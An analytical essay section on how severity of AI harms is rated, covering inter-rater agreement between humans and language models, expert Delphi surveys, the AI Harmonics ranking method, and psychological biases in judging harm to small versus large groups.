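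The reviewers could have agreed on most ratings and still had a kappa of 0.31. Suppose two reviewers each rate 100 cases, putting 90 at level 1 and ten at level 3, but only four of their level 3 ratings coincide. They match on 88 ratings, and chance alone would produce 82 matches, so kappa is (88 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.33. In 84 of the 88 matches, neither reviewer saw a harm. Of the 16 cases where at least one reviewer saw a substantial harm, they agreed on four.

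*MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for language models used in mental health counselling, found a similar contrast in real data. Its model and its human annotators agreed on 78% to 87% of the sampled dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The comparison covered only whether a reply was harmful, which is easier to agree on than how harmful it was.

Several models in the tracker's pilot matched or beat the reviewers' 0.31 without any change to their instructions. The comparison slightly favours the models, though, because the researchers compared each model with a consensus that two people reached by discussion, but compared each reviewer with the other's first attempt. A consensus probably contains fewer mistakes, so an equally good rater should match it more easily.

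The models also differed in how consistent their own answers were. Over three runs on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet Haiku was among the models that most clearly beat the reviewers' score on severity.

The researchers call the study a small pilot and plan a larger one. It covered only ten incidents and ten kinds of harm. The tracker now rates 13 kinds, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* analyses a tracker export containing 44,940 severity ratings.

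Earlier spot checks by Mylius suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels for roughly 20% of incidents. To see how errors of that size affect a ranking, suppose one harm belongs at level 3 and another at level 2, and each rating has a 10% chance of being one level too high and a 10% chance of being one level too low. The two harms will then come out in the right order 83% of the time, tie 16% of the time and swap places 1% of the time. The ratings were much further apart for some incidents, and Mylius traced several of these gaps to sparse or inconsistent reports. A harm to a few dozen people may well get only one short news story, so its rating could be less reliable than most.

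People seem to agree more easily on whether an incident belongs to a category than on how severe it was. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), raters decided whether incidents matched a monitoring question, such as one about injuries from autonomous vehicles. For vehicles, the average kappa was 0.56 between two people and 0.69 between a model and a person. For chatbots, it was 0.68 between two people and 0.81 between a model and a person. There were at most six pairs of people per topic, so the paper treats the result as a sanity check.

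### What the Delphi experts disagreed about

The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated future harms by dividing 100 points among severity levels. Their average scores clustered around level 3, but they disagreed most about catastrophe, and differed sharply over how many points to put on level 5. An average can hide this disagreement completely. An expert who puts all 100 points on level 3 has the same average as one who puts 50 on level 1 and 50 on level 5, even though the first rules out a catastrophe and the second gives it a 50% chance.

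Experts disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as misaligned AI and the centralisation of power, than about risks like cybercrime, where they can start from past losses. Harms to small groups often have a track record too. Agencies have wrongly stopped people's benefits many times, so raters of Case A should at least be able to agree on what usually happens next.

The researchers set a consensus threshold for ratings of how vulnerable each type of organisation or person is to each risk, but not for severity ratings. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% exactly on it. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this threshold, compared with only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Some of this difference may arise because "extremely vulnerable" is the top of the scale, so people who would have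 gone higher all have to give the same answer. If severity ratings follow the same pattern, they will be least consistent in the middle levels, which is where Case A falls.

The experts also disagreed about the baseline for measuring harm. One asked whether the survey meant absolute harm or the difference from a world without the AI system, and gave the example of the kidney formula that delayed transplants. A rater could count all the deaths that followed from the formula's errors, or only those beyond what the most plausible alternative would have caused. That alternative might be an expensive blood test, which the same patients' insurance might not cover.

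When a harm falls on a small group, the choice of baseline can determine whether a rater records an increase or a decrease in harm. Suppose that, before the welfare agency in Case A bought its model, its caseworkers wrongly cut off 100 families a year, five of them from the language minority. The model wrongly cuts off 60 a year, all from the minority. One rater records 60 wrongful evictions, another compares the overall totals and records 40 fewer than before, and a third compares only the minority's totals and records 55 more. All three have read the file correctly, and the survey's anchors don't specify which figure to use.

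### Ranking harms without measuring them

*AI Harmonics* assumes that people may agree on which of two harms is worse even when they can't agree on how much worse it is. Annotators might all put bodily harm above financial loss, and financial loss above a minor inconvenience, without agreeing on the size of either gap. The framework therefore only requires annotators to rank the harms.

In its main application, the framework ranks groups of stakeholders. It doesn't rank injuries or numbers of victims. The method has three steps:

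1. Put the stakeholder groups in order, from the one whose harm counts as least severe to the one whose harm counts as most severe.
2. For each category of harm, work out what share of the annotations falls on each group.
3. Draw a curve with the cumulative share of annotations on the horizontal axis and the groups' ranks, scaled to end at 1, on the vertical axis. The area under the curve is the category's score.

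The area works out to a simple formula:

score = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of groups

Here is an invented example with three groups and ten annotations in each category:

| Category | Businesses (rank 1) | Users (rank 2) | Vulnerable groups (rank 3) | Average rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial harm | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| Physical harm | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.67 |

Physical harm scores higher because more of its annotations fall on the top-ranked group.

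The score can't measure concentration, although the paper says it does, because it is based on an average rank. If all ten annotations fell on users, the average rank would be 2 and the score 0.5. The score would also be 0.5 if the annotations were spread evenly over the three groups.

Averaging also assumes that the steps between ranks are equal, which the framework was meant to avoid. Some evidence suggests they are unequal. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity grew exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, so the steps near the top were much larger than those near the bottom.

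The paper applies the method to 816 annotations from the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection of AI incidents. It ranks nine groups, from artists and content creators at the bottom to the general public at the top. Vulnerable groups come seventh, below the government. The order is illustrative, and users of the framework can change it. With this order, political and economic harm scores highest (0.85), followed by physical and psychological harm (0.73 each). Autonomy and financial harm score lowest (0.53 and 0.51).

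On this scale, a category made up only of cases like Case A would score 0.72 if annotators labelled the families a vulnerable group. A category of cases like Case B would score 0.61 if annotators labelled the shoppers "users" and 0.94 if they labelled them "the general public". The ranking of the two cases therefore depends only on the label. The loss of homes doesn't affect the score, and neither does the number of victims, since 60 families and 2 million shoppers could each be a single annotation.

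The paper reports that its rankings are stable, based on two tests. In the first, the researchers made one, two or five random swaps between neighbours in the order of groups. The rankings of harm categories before and after the swaps had correlations of at least 0.98. In the second, they deleted annotations at random. Deleting 20% changed the scores by only a few hundredths, and the highest and lowest categories stayed the same even when they deleted 80%.

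Both tests are fairly easy to pass. Swapping neighbours in the order doesn't represent a serious dispute, such as whether harm to vulnerable people should come first or last. When the researchers tried the most extreme orders, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Random deletion doesn't reveal consistent mistakes, such as annotators overlooking one small minority, because on average it leaves each group's share unchanged.

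### What makes a harm seem severe?

People consider much more than the number of victims when they judge how severe a harm is. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people over ten months and had them sort cards describing harmful content. Forty of the participants were experts in fields such as content moderation and mental health, and 12 were ordinary social media users. From their answers, the researchers identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions of severity: perspectives, intent, agency, experience, scale, urgency, vulnerability and sphere.

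Scale is only one of the eight dimensions, and vulnerability is a separate one. Scheuerman and colleagues don't give the dimensions weights and describe them as overlapping, so adding them up would risk double counting.

One of their examples is Gamergate, a harassment campaign that began in 2014 with a blog post about the game developer Zoë Quinn. Women who defended Quinn received prolonged rape and death threats, while the male journalist named in the same allegations was accused only of misconduct. Giving the whole campaign a single severity level would hide that difference.

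Even when raters know how many people a harm affects, the number often has little effect on their ratings. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Raters who judged harms this way would give little weight to the 2 million victims in Case B, which would raise Case A's rating relative to Case B's. But they would also rate the eviction of 6,000 families about the same as the eviction of 60.

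People may respond more strongly to the share of a group affected than to the number of people affected. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found that people valued saving 4,500 lives more in a small refugee camp than in a large one. This too would raise Case A's severity rating, if raters knew that the 240 victims were most of the local minority.

Naming a victim can also change how people respond. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one seven-year-old girl gave more than twice as much as those who read statistics about millions of people. However, a larger replication in 2023 found no such difference, so the effect may be weak or depend on the setting. If the effect is real, raters would rate Case A as more severe after a newspaper profiled one of the families than when the evictions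 were only 60 closed files.

### Affected people or outside experts?

Most published ratings come from experts. *AI Harmonics* aims to give a voice to the people AI harms, but experts annotated its incidents. The Delphi survey admitted only people with at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. These experts judged AI users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but those people could rate the risks only if they also qualified as experts. Among the participants whose region is recorded, 79% came from Europe or North America, while three people came from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from Africa.

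The best argument for asking affected people is that they know what happened to them. An outsider can see that a family lost its home, but may not know that a child stopped attending school or that the parents are too frightened to claim benefits. Severity judgments also vary between communities. Jiang and colleagues found that people in different countries disagreed significantly about which kinds of content were worse, so a panel from one culture can misjudge a harm in another.

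Experts are better placed than victims to compare cases, because they can apply the same anchor to hundreds of incidents, while most victims know only their own. Victims may also have compensation at stake. But experts have biases too, and the Delphi researchers warn that the experts in their study may have been especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

Affected people sometimes rate a harm as less severe than outsiders do. Health researchers have often found that people with a chronic illness or disability rate their lives as better than outsiders imagine. Sackett and Torrance (1978), for example, found that dialysis patients rated life on dialysis higher than the general public did. The patients may know something that healthy people don't, or they may have adapted to their condition even though it is still a loss. Either way, a family that lost its home three years ago might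 rate the harm lower than it would have on the day of the eviction.

Affected people are the better judges of per-person severity, and outsiders are better placed to count the victims and compare cases, so it makes sense to divide the work between them. Consultation, which the Council of Europe's HUDERIA recommends, could provide the severity judgments, but only if the organisation looks for the people it harmed. If the agency in Case A has 300,000 claimants and invites 1,000 of them at random to rate its mistakes, there is a 45% chance that the panel will include none of the 240 victims. Even if it includes one or two, their answers will barely change the average.
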